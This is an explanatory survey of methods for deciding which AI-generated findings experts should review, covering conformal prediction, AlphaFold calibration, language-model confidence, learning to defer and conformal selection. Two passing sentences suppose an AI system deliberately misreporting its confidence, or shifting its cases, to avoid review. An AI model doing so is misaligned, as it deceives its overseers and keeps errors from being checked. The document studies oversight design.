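In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) turn these sets into a routing rule. If a set contains only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person. They tested the rule on photographs of everyday objects and animals, where the list of possible answers is short and people can label an image in seconds.

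The 95% applies to all the sets together, so more than 5% of the accepted answers can be wrong. Suppose the method returns a single answer, which is accepted, for 800 of 1,000 cases and two answers for the other 200. If every pair contains the correct answer, all 50 permitted misses could fall among the 800 accepted answers, an error rate of 6.25%. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) addresses this problem more directly by selecting outputs from large AI models so that the expected share of bad ones among those selected stays below a chosen limit. A simple predictor trained on rough measures of uncertainty was often enough to make the selection.

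Conformal guarantees also hold only on average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25. The paper explains that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 95% for every individual only by making predictions too vague to be useful.

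Even a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients requires much wider predictions. One way to get it is to demand 99.5% overall, because if every miss fell in a single group of that size, the group's error rate would still be only 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better.

The exchangeability assumption is harder to satisfy in research than in a clinic or a photo collection. The calibration set can contain only questions that experts have already answered, but researchers on a discovery project deliberately look for proteins, materials or theorems unlike the known ones. This difference between old and new cases is called *distribution shift*. When it occurs, the guarantee no longer applies, and the method does not detect the problem.

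### AlphaFold's scores against experiments

AlphaFold is the best-studied scientific case because experiments can later show whether its predictions were right. It gives each amino acid in a protein a score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100, that estimates how well the predicted structure around that amino acid matches the real one. A score of 90 is therefore an estimate of the prediction's quality, not a 90% chance that it is correct.

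Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with structures that X-ray crystallography had determined. They measured how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid was from its experimental position:

| pLDDT | Typical (median) error, Å | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
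| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

A difference of 2 ångströms (Å; 1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre) is often enough to matter when fitting a drug into a protein. Proteins flex, so some difference between structures is natural. When researchers crystallised the same molecule in two different ways, about 5% of the atoms differed by more than 2 Å. The rate was twice as high for AlphaFold's most confident predictions.

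The scores thus rank the predictions correctly, but one in ten confident positions is still substantially off. Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at 733 amino acids that the original publications had singled out for discussion. The predicted side chain clearly contradicted the experiment in 7% of them, the same share as elsewhere.

Sarti and Cazals (2026) report a less reassuring result in *Fold or flop*. They built a second score from how tightly the amino acids pack together and ran it on 23,393 AlphaFold predictions for human proteins. In 3,711 of them (16%), at least a tenth of the amino acids had a pLDDT of 70 or more but looked implausible by the packing score. Most of these were long, bent helices, which AlphaFold sometimes predicts in stretches of protein that have no fixed shape.

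This is a count of disagreements, since nobody has determined the true structure of most of these proteins, and Sarti and Cazals could not measure their own score's accuracy in the usual way. The pattern is still plausible because AlphaFold learned its confidence from experimentally resolved structures, and a stretch without a fixed shape is hard to resolve. Two standard checks of local geometry also flagged few of the bent helices, which are odd only in their overall shape.

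Distribution shift measurably affects AlphaFold's scores for *complexes*, in which several proteins bind together. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) examines ipTM, a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how the proteins fit together. Researchers often use ipTM as a cutoff, as if 0.8 meant an 80% chance of success. In the study, ipTM ranked complexes well but overstated the chance of a high-quality prediction, with a calibration error of 0.33 on complexes of antibodies and their targets.

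*Isotonic regression* largely corrected this miscalibration, reducing the calibration error to 0.01 on later complexes of the same kind. The method uses cases with known answers to replace each score with an observed success rate, and it never gives a higher score a lower rate. It therefore preserves the ranking, except that some scores may become tied.

Sagadinov and colleagues then fitted the correction to one general collection of complexes and applied it to another. For medium-quality predictions, this shift made the corrected probabilities less reliable than the uncorrected ones, raising the calibration error from 0.09 to 0.16. The ranking hardly changed, with the AUROC staying at about 0.88. Refitting the correction with about 30 complexes from the new collection was enough to beat the uncorrected scores. The imaginary laboratory could review 30 complexes in 60 hours, at two hours each,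 but refitting requires their true structures, which have to be determined by experiment.

### Agreement as a substitute for confidence

A model's confidence can be nearly useless for one choice even when it is useful for another. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. Each model made 25 predictions for each protein and molecule. Picking the prediction with the highest ipTM, a confidence score, gave a correct answer 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random.

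This is partly because about three-quarters of the sets were entirely right or entirely wrong, so the choice of prediction made no difference. The scores were better at separating the pairs a model had solved from those it had not, with an average AUROC of 0.76. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports almost the same figure for AlphaFold 3's confidence in small molecules bound to one viral protein.

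Broster and colleagues got better results by ignoring the confidence scores and measuring how closely the 25 predictions agreed. This raised the average AUROC to 0.87. The measure needs no extra training or experimental structure, only repeated runs, which are easier to obtain than expert time. But it can miss errors, because a model may give the same wrong answer 25 times.

### Language models on open problems

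A language model can simply state a probability when someone asks for one. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested such statements on research mathematics. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a leading model of summer 2026, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give its chance of success on each. After removing problems that already had solutions or had no clear statement, they were left with 87:

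| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The stated chances averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine, or 10%. Khaitan and colleagues also calculated the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and the model's 0.35 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

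The model's ranking of the problems was much better than its stated probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. Someone with computing time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose the ones it ranked highest. This estimate of the ranking's quality is rough because it rests on nine successes, some of them closely related.

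The model gave these figures before it attempted each problem, so they measure how well it predicts its own success. A routing rule for finished proofs instead needs the chance that a particular proof is correct. The model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of the problem as nearly a full proof, and this source of overconfidence may affect both estimates.

Tests on easier questions suggest that difficulty is part of the explanation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that they were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If that pattern extends to research, models' stated confidence will be least reliable on the hardest problems, where experts are scarcest.

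Models also differ a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed every answer and reported 25% confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.19. Five models did worse than that, while the best two reached 0.10. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question matched those two on the Brier score despite getting fewer answers right, because the volunteer had a good sense of which answers were doubtful. The questions ranged from arithmetic to the fifth word of a book chapter, so the results are better evidence of differences between models than of their reliability in science.

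*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained to predict which of two research ideas will work better, a task closer to the choice a laboratory faces. These models ranked ideas better than much larger models without that training, but their probabilities were still badly calibrated.

### Rewarding honest confidence

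Ordinary training contributes to the problem. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt receives none.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the model also pays for misplaced confidence. Let q be its stated confidence and c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

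reward = c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer now loses 0.96 at 98% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting the answer's real chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct, rather than one that is almost certainly wrong with a confidence near zero.

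The researchers trained a small language model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error on such questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, at almost the same accuracy. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.40 before either kind of training. It fell to 0.21 with the researchers' training and rose slightly to 0.46 with ordinary training.

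The new reward also helped on unfamiliar tasks, but an average gap of 21 points is far too large for a rule that accepts findings at 95% confidence. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning. Both methods depend on questions with known answers, which open research problems lack. Separately, a system might deliberately misreport its confidence to avoid review.

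*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) warns that people may trust a well-calibrated model more readily, so its remaining errors on unfamiliar cases, or on cases where correct answers are rare, could do more damage than the same errors from a visibly overconfident model.

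## How can a system learn which cases to hand to which expert?

Chow's rule, in the form used so far, assumes that an expert who reviews a finding always judges it correctly. But experts make mistakes, often on the same cases that are hard for the model. A low confidence score indicates that the model may get a case wrong, but it doesn't show whether the expert would do better.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. A rule that hands over cases when the model is unsure would send all of these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, if the doctor knows some illness especially well, the model should hand over cases of that illness even when it is fairly confident.

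### The gain from a review

The *gain from deferral* is the expert's chance of being right minus the model's. If the laboratory would otherwise accept a finding without reading it, the model's chance is the probability q that the finding is correct. The expert's chance is the probability e that their verdict on the finding is correct, so the gain is e − q.

Suppose the laboratory has two types of finding, with at least 50 of each, and time for 50 reviews:

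| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Expert's chance of being right | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Gain per review | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Extra correct answers from 50 reviews | 1 | 10 |

A confidence rule would assign all 50 reviews to type A, because the model's confidence is lower for those findings. The experts would work for 100 hours and add one correct answer, whereas the same hours spent on type B would add ten.

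If the expert is equally accurate on every case, deferring helps most where the model is least confident, so choosing cases by expected gain and choosing them by low confidence select the same cases. Madras and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary abstention is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's expected loss is the same for every case.

### Training on two records

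*Learning to defer* trains a routing rule on past cases for which the developers have both the right answer and the expert's answer. The system has a classifier, which answers the question, and a *rejector*, which decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, judge the two parts by a single *joint loss*:

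joint loss = share of cases the classifier keeps and gets wrong + share of cases the expert receives and gets wrong

Suppose there are 50 findings of each type. If the expert takes type A and the model takes type B, the expert is expected to make 19 errors and the model 12.5, for a total of 31.5 in 100 findings. If they swap, the expert is expected to make 2.5 errors and the model 20, for a total of 22.5. The nine-error difference between these totals is the difference between the two gains in the table.

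The rejector minimises the joint loss if it defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so the rejector has to learn from examples, and an error count is hard to learn from. Training a neural network involves many tiny adjustments, each chosen to lower the loss. Most tiny adjustments change no decisions, so the error count stays the same and doesn't show which adjustments would help. Researchers therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the count.

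Mozannar and Sontag construct theirs by treating "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, the network divides a total of 1 between "yes", "no" and "ask". The loss on each training case is

loss = −log(share given to the right answer) − log(share given to "ask")

where the second term counts only if the expert was right. When the expert was wrong, the network learns only to find the right answer. When the expert was right, the two terms pull in different directions, and the balance depends on how often the expert is right about similar cases.

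Over many cases, the loss is lowest when the network gives the likeliest answer a share of q/(1 + e) and "ask" a share of e/(1 + e), where q is the chance that the answer is right and e is the chance that the expert is right. "Ask" therefore gets the larger share exactly when e is greater than q. For type B, the likelier of "yes" and "no" gets 0.75/1.95, or 0.38, and "ask" gets 0.95/1.95, or 0.49, so the network defers. If the model had a 98% chance of being right and the expert 95%, the shares would be 0.50 and 0.49, and the network would answer by itself. A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss, which was not true of the loss that Madras and colleagues had used.

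The surrogate is less suitable when a laboratory wants probabilities as well as decisions, because it can imply impossible values for the expert's accuracy. If "ask" has a share s, the implied accuracy is s/(1 − s), so a share of 0.6 implies that the expert is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick showed in 2022 that this flaw produces miscalibrated estimates, and proposed a loss that treats whether the expert is right as a separate yes-or-no question. Ranking findings by gain requires such estimates of the expert's accuracy.

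### Training the two parts together or separately

In *one-stage* training, developers train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In *two-stage* training, they first train the classifier and freeze it, then train a router to send each case to either the classifier or one of the experts.

Mozannar and Sontag give an example that favours training the classifier and the rejector together. The data fall into two groups, an expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only separate answers with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does well on neither. With joint training, the larger group can go to the expert and the line can be fitted to the smaller one. The advantage should be greatest when the model is simple or the data are scarce.

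Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that a classifier trained jointly with its deferral rule does worst on the cases it would normally hand over, which it must answer itself if the expert goes on leave. A laboratory that uses a commercial language model will usually have to train the deferral rule separately anyway, because it cannot retrain the model to suit the strengths of its own experts.

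The consistency guarantee also applies only when training can search every possible function, whereas real training searches a limited family. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the early surrogate losses for several experts did not guarantee that minimising them would find an error-free rule when the family contains one. The missing guarantee matters less in research, where an error-free routing rule is unlikely to exist.

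### Putting a price on a review

The expert in the example is better than the model on both types, so a rule without a capacity limit would defer every case. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when the expert can take only a fixed share of cases, the system should rank them by gain and defer from the top until the capacity runs out.

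Suppose a third type, C, has a gain of 0.08 per review, and one week's candidates for review look like this:

| Type | Findings | Gain per review | Reviewed if capacity is 50 | Reviewed if capacity is 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 30 | 0.20 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 0.08 | 20 | 60 |
| A | 100 | 0.02 | 0 | 10 |

With 50 reviews, the laboratory gains 7.6 correct answers, of which the last review adds 0.08. This last gain is the *shadow price* of a review, the number of correct answers that one more would add. At that rate, another correct answer would take 12.5 reviews, or 25 expert hours at two hours each. Doubling the capacity to 100 reviews raises the total gain to only 11 and lowers the shadow price to 0.02. Another correct answer would then take 100 expert hours, which is a strong argument against hiring a third team.

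With several experts, the system subtracts a separate penalty from each one's chance of being right, then gives the case to the expert or model with the highest score. Suppose the penalty is 0.15 for a busy specialist, 0.03 for a generalist and zero for the model. If their chances of being right are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.75, their scores are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, so the generalist gets the case. On a harder case, with chances of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.60, the scores are 0.75, 0.62 and 0.60, so the specialist gets it.

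Wu and colleagues treat each capacity as a quota that the person or model must fill over the long run. A laboratory would do better to treat expert capacity as an upper limit and stop deferring cases when doing so brings no further gain, even if the experts have hours left. The calculation also counts all correct answers equally, although some findings matter far more than others.

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) shows that workload limits can lower accuracy. On images of colon tissue, three experts had accuracies of 91%, 87% and 99%, and a classifier had 82%. Without limits, a deferral system sent every image to the best expert and reached 99.42%. When it had to divide the images roughly equally among the three experts and the classifier, accuracy fell to 96.35%. Dividing them that way at random would have lowered accuracy to about 90%, so the system avoided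 most of that loss by choosing which images went to whom.

### Nine simulated fraud analysts

Alves and colleagues, mostly at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system called DeCCaF to handle these limits. A classifier estimates the chance that a bank-account application is fraudulent, and a second model estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of applications at once, choosing the combination with the best expected result that keeps every analyst within their workload limit. Only the solver uses these limits, so a manager can change them when an analyst is away without retraining either model.

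The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, whereas many earlier methods needed a decision from every expert. It learns from the whole team's decisions together, with the analyst's identity as one of its inputs, which helps when no analyst has decided many past cases.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million synthetic applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and nine synthetic analysts and the classifier each judged about a tenth of the flagged ones. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the application's details. The tests covered six scenarios, which varied in the share of applications flagged and the cost of rejecting an honest customer.

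DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average and was clearly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. In one of the middle scenarios, the cost per 100 flagged applications was 4.6 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment, 3.6 for an earlier deferral method and 3.4 for DeCCaF.

In the two scenarios where rejecting an honest customer carried the lowest penalty, the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right worse than a coin toss would. DeCCaF did no better than random assignment in one of these scenarios. It still beat random assignment in the other, possibly because it could identify which cases suited the classifier. A routing rule's estimates of the machine can therefore be useful even when it predicts people poorly.

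The results also depend on the people having handled about 90% of the flagged cases, which is an unusually large share. The imaginary laboratory's experts can review only 5% of its findings, so choosing which findings to review matters much more there than choosing who reviews them.

Alves and colleagues note that deferral can make a good analyst look bad to a manager, because giving the hardest cases to the best analyst raises that analyst's error rate. They suggest occasionally giving each analyst randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison between analysts and provide data for retraining.

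### Collecting fewer expert answers

Training a routing rule takes up some of the expert time it is meant to save. If two experts must each review 1,000 training examples at two hours apiece, the laboratory uses 4,000 hours, or its entire review capacity for 40 weeks, before the system routes any findings.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cost by requesting an answer from at most one expert per example. Its algorithm keeps a set of candidate routing rules and drops those that fit the evidence poorly. For each example, it picks an expert at random and measures how much the remaining candidates disagree about that expert. The more they disagree, the more likely it is to request the expert's answer. It gives extra weight to answers it had only a small chance of requesting, so that the sample remains representative.

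Across ten standard datasets, the method matched the accuracy of a system that collected every expert's answer on every example. The method needed about 35–40% as many expert answers when there were two possible labels, and under 30% when there were more. At 40%, the laboratory would need 16 weeks of expert time instead of 40.

Part of the saving comes from limiting questions to one per example. That limit alone halves the number of questions with two experts and cuts it by 96% with the 26 experts in one dataset. The simulated experts were also unusually easy to tell apart, since each was always right about one class and guessed at random on the others. Specialists with overlapping skills would probably require more questions.

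Bary and colleagues use a conformal method that doesn't require training a router. It sends a case to a person unless the set of plausible answers contains only one. If the set contains "cat" and "dog", the method compares how well each person has told cats from dogs in the past and sends the case to the one with the best record, even if that person confuses ships with lorries. People can join or leave at any time, as long as the system has some of their past answers.

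In this test, which used real human labels on a collection of small photographs, the best version reached 99.57% accuracy. Its model alone reached 92.39%, and a benchmark that used the most accurate available person for each image reached 98.95%. The number of images per person consulted fell from 49 to 4.

That elevenfold reduction comes mostly from spreading the work over more people. The most accurate versions of the method still sent about 5,600 to 8,600 of the 9,000 test images to a person. This is practical with 2,571 participants, but it would hardly help a laboratory with two specialists. On a second dataset, where the models were more accurate than the people, only about 3 to 12 of 200 images needed a person.

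The method also needs many past answers from each person. In one test, it lost its advantage over the best-person benchmark when it had only about 150 answers per participant. The benchmark relied on hindsight, so the method could still be useful even if it falls below that level. But even 150 reviews would take one of the laboratory's experts 300 hours.

### Experts who tire and cases that change

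All the calculations so far treat an expert's accuracy as fixed. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let it change with the number of cases the expert has already handled. In their system, FALCON, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after n cases = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k(n − midpoint)))

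Here k sets how steeply accuracy declines. With a peak of 95%, a floor of 50%, k = 0.09 and a midpoint at 100 cases, accuracy is about 89% after 80 cases, 73% after 100 and 56% after 120.

Each deferral leaves the expert a little more tired for the next case. FALCON is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and receives a reward for each correct answer. Its input includes the case and the expert's workload so far. During training, one penalty rises when the system overuses the expert and another rises when it underuses the expert, which keeps the workload near a chosen level.

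Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image datasets, across every division of work between model and expert. On the dataset with the most classes, FALCON's average accuracy was 74.0%, against 71.0% for the best alternative. On the other three, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. When all the methods had trained on the fatigue pattern being tested, FALCON led by 5 points if experts tired rapidly but by less than 1 point if they stayed alert.

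These tests used simulated experts. In one check, their performance followed a decline measured in a study of radiologists, whose rate of finding cancers fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON still did best, but the test used images of colon tissue rather than mammograms.

In the earlier example, a 12-point drop in the expert's accuracy would reduce the gain from reviewing type B from 0.20 to 0.08 and turn the gain on type A into a loss of 0.10. But the laboratory's experts do perhaps four reviews a day, and nobody has measured a fatigue curve for that kind of work. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring, but a 40-page proof is probably more tiring to review than a short calculation.

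The cases can change as well as the people. A new type of finding can make the estimates for both the model and the expert unreliable, and somebody trying to avoid review could cause such a change deliberately. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) proposes switching between deferral rules. Its two methods switch based on *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having too little relevant data rather than from randomness that more data wouldn't remove. In fraud detection, both outperformed earlier methods and improved calibration. A laboratory could similarly use a learned rule for familiar findings and a more cautious one for findings that look unlike any in its records.

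### Queues and delay

Ranking a week's findings by gain is easy when they are all available at once, but if they arrive one at a time, the system has to decide on each before it knows what will come next.

Wu and colleagues handle this with a *virtual queue*, a running number for each expert that rises when the expert is getting more than their share of cases. If the expert's share is 5%, each case sent to them adds 0.95 to the number, and each case sent elsewhere subtracts 0.05, down to a minimum of zero. After one review, the number takes 19 other cases to return to zero. The system subtracts a multiple of this number from the expert's estimated accuracy, so the queue acts as a self-adjusting shadow price.

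The method also learns what each expert is good at as it assigns cases. In one test, a human annotator and a neural network classified noisy photographs, and learned assignment made fewer errors than random assignment at every workload tested. The method does make extra errors while it learns, though. With two classifiers trained on tissue images from different hospitals, the error rate was about 23% when they shared the work equally, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that used all the answers in advance and had no workload limits.

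Assigning cases in batches modestly improved the results in a test on bank-marketing data. Medium-sized batches did best, because very small ones made it hard to balance the workload and very large ones delayed the feedback that the system needed to learn. Batching also makes every case wait, which matters more for an urgent medical diagnosis than for most research findings.

A virtual queue tracks only shares, not the actual backlog, and none of these tests measured the harm done while a case waits for an expert. If the laboratory sets its cut-off slightly too low and sends 60 findings a week to experts who can review 50, the backlog reaches 520 findings after a year, which is more than ten weeks of work. The laboratory has to raise the cut-off until findings above it arrive no faster than experts can review them.

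### From labelled pictures to research claims

The mathematics of weighing the benefit of expert review against the expert time it takes applies to any field. The measured improvements are much harder to carry over to science because of how researchers obtained them. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real decisions were difficult to obtain, and most later work has done the same. When studies did use answers from real people, those answers were often labels for photographs of everyday things that already had a correct label.

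Research claims rarely come with a short list of possible answers. If a laboratory records only yes or no when a referee checks a proof, it loses findings such as a gap that takes an hour to repair, or a correct proof of a theorem that nobody asked about. These methods would need separate scores for correctness, ease of repair and relevance, and an expert may be good at judging one and poor at judging another.

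A laboratory also has much shorter records of its experts' decisions. Alves and colleagues gave their system about 2,900 past decisions from each of nine analysts, or 26,100 in total. At 50 reviews a week, the laboratory would need ten years to collect as many, and by then both the AI system and the questions would have changed.

A more basic difficulty is that measuring an expert's accuracy requires getting the right answer from another source. A bank eventually discovers many frauds, but for a new mathematical argument, the expert's verdict may be the only evidence. If the laboratory treats that verdict as the truth, the expert's accuracy is 100% by definition. The gain becomes 1 − q, and the system goes back to sending experts the cases the model is least sure about.

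Tests with planted errors partly solve this problem. An expert could review 25 test findings of type A and 25 of type B, using one week's capacity. If the expert's true accuracy were 62% on type A and 95% on type B, the estimates would typically be off by about 10 and 4 percentage points, respectively. This would usually be enough to show that the expert is much better at type B. Telling 62% from 60% would take more than 2,000 tests, but there is little reason to try, because a gain that small would add only one correct answer in 50 reviews.

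Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones an AI system makes. Madras and colleagues suggest that developers could also pool decisions from many people, since people tend to find similar cases difficult. Pooling could show which types of finding experts generally judge well, though it would help less in deciding which of two specialists should read a particular proof.

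## Which findings are worth an expert's hour, and how many should be checked at random?

The gain from deferral does not account for how much a finding matters or how long it takes to review. An error in a minor result may mislead nobody, while an error in a lemma can invalidate every proof that uses it. Checking the lemma may take an hour or a month.

Suppose a finding will go forward unless an expert stops it. A review then prevents a loss only if the finding is wrong and the expert notices, which suggests a simple rule:

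priority = chance the finding is wrong × chance the expert would notice × loss if the error stands / hours needed

Compare a doubtful but minor finding with one that is probably sound but supports many others:

doubtful minor finding: 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 / 2 = 0.18

probably sound finding: 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 / 4 = 0.20

The second finding ranks slightly higher, even though the AI system is 95% confident in it and reviewing it takes twice as long. If the laboratory had plenty of both kinds, spending 100 expert hours on important findings would prevent 20 units of loss, compared with 18 for minor ones. A rule based on confidence alone would always choose the minor findings. Chow's rule is the special case in which experts never err, all losses and review times are equal, and experts review whatever saves more time than it takes.

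Researchers who repeat published experiments must also choose, since they can repeat only a few. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert et al., 2023) defines the value of a replication by the importance of the original study and the uncertainty of its findings. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a chapter in a handbook on reproducing research, adds feasibility, which corresponds roughly to the hours in the formula.

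### What the priority rule leaves out

The loss figures are the weakest part of the calculation because they depend partly on what people value, whereas experts can check a probability against later results. The probably sound finding comes first only if its loss is above 18. A colleague who puts the loss at 15 would give it a priority of 0.15 and read the minor finding instead. Such disagreements are normal, and FORRT notes that researchers dispute which studies are worth replicating at all. A laboratory can at least recalculate its ranking with high and low loss figures and see which findings stay near the top.

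The formula also leaves out the value of confirming a true discovery. If a laboratory will drop a hypothesis unless an expert supports it, a mistaken hypothesis causes no loss without review, so the formula gives the review a priority of zero. The useful quantity is then the chance that the hypothesis is right, times the chance that the expert would recognise this, times the benefit of pursuing it, divided by the hours of review. A hypothesis with a 5% chance of being right, an 80% chance of being recognised if it is right, and a benefit of 20 would score 0.20 for a four-hour review, the same as the probably sound finding.

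Findings may also depend on each other. If 20 results use the same lemma, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong because of it, scoring them separately counts one risk 20 times. Reviewing the lemma once could remove most of that risk, and the 20 scores should then fall. If the lemma is wrong, experts should stop reading the results that use it until somebody repairs it. This problem arose with the withdrawn mathematics manuscripts discussed in the next section.

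### Choosing candidates for expensive tests

When the next step is a laboratory experiment, a team may care less about individual losses than about how many of its tests will be wasted. Jin and Candès (2022) developed *conformal selection* for this purpose in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*. The team sets a limit on the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected candidates that turn out not to be what it wanted.

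The method works with any model that scores candidates. In drug discovery, the calibration set consists of compounds that chemists have already found to be active or inactive. In its simplest form, with no tied scores, each new candidate receives a *p-value*:

p = (1 + inactive calibration compounds that scored higher) / (1 + all calibration compounds)

A small p-value means few inactive compounds looked as promising as the candidate. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sets the cutoff. With m candidates and a limit of q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than qk/m, and selects the k candidates with the smallest p-values.

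Suppose there are 999 calibration compounds, 200 candidates and a limit of 10%. The seven smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.005. The sixth passes because it is no more than 0.1 × 6/200, or 0.003. The seventh fails because it is more than 0.1 × 7/200, or 0.0035. If all the later ones fail too, the laboratory tests six compounds. A cutoff of 0.003 should let through at most 200 × 0.003 = 0.6 inactive candidates on average, which is 10% of six. Jin and Candès prove that the limit still holds when the data determine the cutoff.

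They tried the method on a dataset of 41,127 compounds that chemists had screened for activity against HIV. About 3% were active. In each of 100 trials, a small neural network trained on 60% of the compounds, another 20% served for calibration, and the method chose from the remaining 8,200 or so:

| Limit on false discovery rate | Compounds selected | False share of selection | Share of active compounds found |
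|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 26 | 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 64 | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 240 | 49% | 41% |

The method kept the share of false positives within each limit, but at the strictest limit it missed more than 90% of the active compounds. At a 50% limit, about half the tests would fail, but the laboratory would find about 120 active compounds instead of the 24 it would find at 10%. A 10% limit would therefore be a poor choice for a team that can afford 240 tests. A better model would probably find more active compounds at every limit, since this network had very little training.

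Ordinary conformal prediction did much worse at this task. When Jin and Candès selected every compound whose 90% prediction set contained only "active", about 80% of the selected compounds were inactive. With 99% prediction sets, more than 35% were still inactive. Conformal prediction's guarantee limits errors among all 8,200 compounds, not within the short list.

Conformal selection still requires the new candidates to be exchangeable with the calibration set. Jin and Candès warn that this may fail if chemists chose earlier compounds for particular features, or if the search moves to a new biological target. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) studies changes in the share of active compounds and points out that accurate rankings alone do not control false discoveries. The calibration results can also be wrong, a problem that *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*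 (2026) addresses for data such as drug assays. The same problem would arise if a laboratory calibrated on the verdicts of fallible experts.

Even when the assumptions hold, the limit applies to the average share of false picks across many possible lists, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses that the share in one particular list can be higher. The limit also counts every false pick equally, so a team would need the priority rule, or something like it, to account for some errors being more serious than others.

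### Errors are visible only where experts look

Both methods require knowing how often findings are wrong, but a laboratory can tell whether a finding is wrong only by checking it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty and illustrated it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come only from defendants whom judges already considered safe to release.

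D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment records showed which of them was right. But loans that officers refused had no repayment records, so the company could not check whether the system would have been right to approve them.

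A routing rule can look excellent simply because experts check only the findings it selects. In the imaginary laboratory, the confidence rule leads experts to 20 of the week's 82 errors, or 24%. But the laboratory knows about only those 20, so the rule appears to catch 100%. Without further information, the laboratory can say only that the total lies between 20 errors, if all 950 unread findings are correct, and 970, if all of them are wrong.

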